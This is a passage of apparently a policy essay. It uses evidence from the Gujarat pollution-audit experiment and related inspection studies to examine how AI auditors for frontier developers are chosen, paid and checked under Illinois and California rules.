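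The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The change had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
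- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers also made secret back-checks at some of these, which revealed how honest ordinary audits were. The results for particles in factory smoke were especially bad:

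| Readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75 to 100 per cent of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, back-checks found 56 per cent of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85 per cent, so about 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

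The new rules reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors did not become completely honest, but nearly all the pressure to lie seems to have come from the way factories hired them. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported higher pollution under the new rules. So the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

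Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

This is the best evidence that auditors' incentives affect real harm as well as paperwork. But the experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory under the new rules got all four. Fear of back-checks alone might have made auditors honest, or the higher fee alone might have let them do the job properly.

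The researchers would have needed to try every combination of the four parts to separate their effects. That would have meant 16 groups of about 30 factories each, probably too few per group to detect anything but a very large effect. Reporting improved further when the accuracy pay began, a year after the other parts, but other things may have changed between the two years.

The researchers also had reasons to expect each part to depend on the others. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if factories could keep hiring auditors known for leniency. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them. A government that copied only the cheapest part might therefore not get the same result.

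AI regulators might get less from the full package than Gujarat did. A back-checker can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The regulator in Gujarat could also close factories or cut off their electricity and water, and about 10 per cent of the factories in the study had lost a utility connection in the year before it began. Factories therefore had good reason to fear an honest audit. In Illinois, a frontier developer risks a fine of at most $3 million.

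### Who pays, who returns and who inspects

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 private audits of working conditions at factories that supplied international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

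These results agree with those from Gujarat, but they are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the auditors at random or repeated their inspections. A factory that pays for its own audit may have better conditions, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the earlier ones. The researchers allowed for many differences between factories, but they could not measure the violations that auditors missed.

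If familiarity does make auditors lenient, AI companies should change auditors from time to time. But a new evaluator of Anthropic would have to learn what METR already knows from its repeated reviews. A company could instead keep the same audit organisation and change the people who lead the review.

Better evidence that inspections can prevent harm comes from California's workplace safety agency, which chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by about 9 per cent after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections led employers to cut jobs or go out of business.

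If a group of workplaces would otherwise have had 1,000 injuries, inspections would prevent about 90 of them. But the inspectors worked for the government, arrived without warning, took no money from the employer and could impose fines. Private auditors who lack those advantages might achieve much less, as auditors did under the old system in Gujarat.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

In Illinois and California, the company under audit chooses its auditor and may pay it, an arrangement that the researchers removed from the old Gujarat system.

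| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The researchers, at random | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit |
| **Who pays** | A central fund | The developer may | The company may |
| **How the fee works** | Fixed at first, with higher pay for accuracy in the second year | It may not depend on the result. | It must be at "reasonable market rates" and may not depend on the result. |
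| **Other ties** | The factory could not dismiss the auditor. | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. | The auditor may not depend on the company operationally or answer to its managers. |
| **Repeat checks of the auditor's work** | 20 per cent of readings | None required | None required |

The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an auditor can still lose future contracts over a bad one. Suppose an AI audit earns the auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the client for five more years. A critical report that halves the chance of keeping the client costs the auditor an expected $5 million. The Illinois General Assembly banned financial interests between auditors and developers, but the hope of repeat business probably does not legally count as one.

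California's rule on rates has a different weakness, because the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy sets no minimum fee. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to cover an honest audit, so the rate itself was a sign of fraud. California could solve this by treating a rate as unreasonable if it is too low to cover the work. California plans to examine its auditors and can remove those who mislead it, but Gujarat also certified its auditors and could strike them off.

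There is a good case for letting the company pay for its audit. The company creates the risk and profits from the product, so taxpayers should not have to cover the cost. Voluntary audits would hardly exist if companies could not buy them. Letting the company choose its auditor is harder to defend, but it also has advantages. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and a lottery might assign a developer an auditor who knows very little about risks such as biological weapons. A developer may also give better access to an auditor it trusts with its secrets. And if a government assigned auditors, it could send a hostile one to a company it disliked.

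These arguments justify making the company pay for the audit much more than they justify letting it choose the auditor. As in Gujarat, the state could collect the fee and assign the auditor. It could choose from a short list of firms with the right skills and no conflicts of interest, drawing the name at random in public to limit political favouritism. The developer could object to an auditor who worked for a competitor, but not to one with a reputation for strictness.

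Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before taking jobs at AI companies, and they want people leaving AI companies to wait before becoming auditors. They also propose standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for an auditor who will accept a narrower review. Such terms might have helped at Brumadinho if they had set the minimum factor of safety before Vale looked for a firm to certify the dam as stable.

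Donors can also pay for audits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, so it had no audit fee to lose. But donors can also withdraw their funding, and an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to grant it access. Insurers could pay, as they did for boiler inspections, but they have no reason to pay for audits of AI risks they now exclude from coverage.

Back-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat design to add to the Illinois audits, because developers could still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent reviews of audit quality, and these reviews could serve as back-checks. If ten developers each spend $2 million on an audit, and repeating a fifth of the work costs a fifth as much, back-checks would add $4 million a year. The team repeating the work would need its own access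 to the developer's records.
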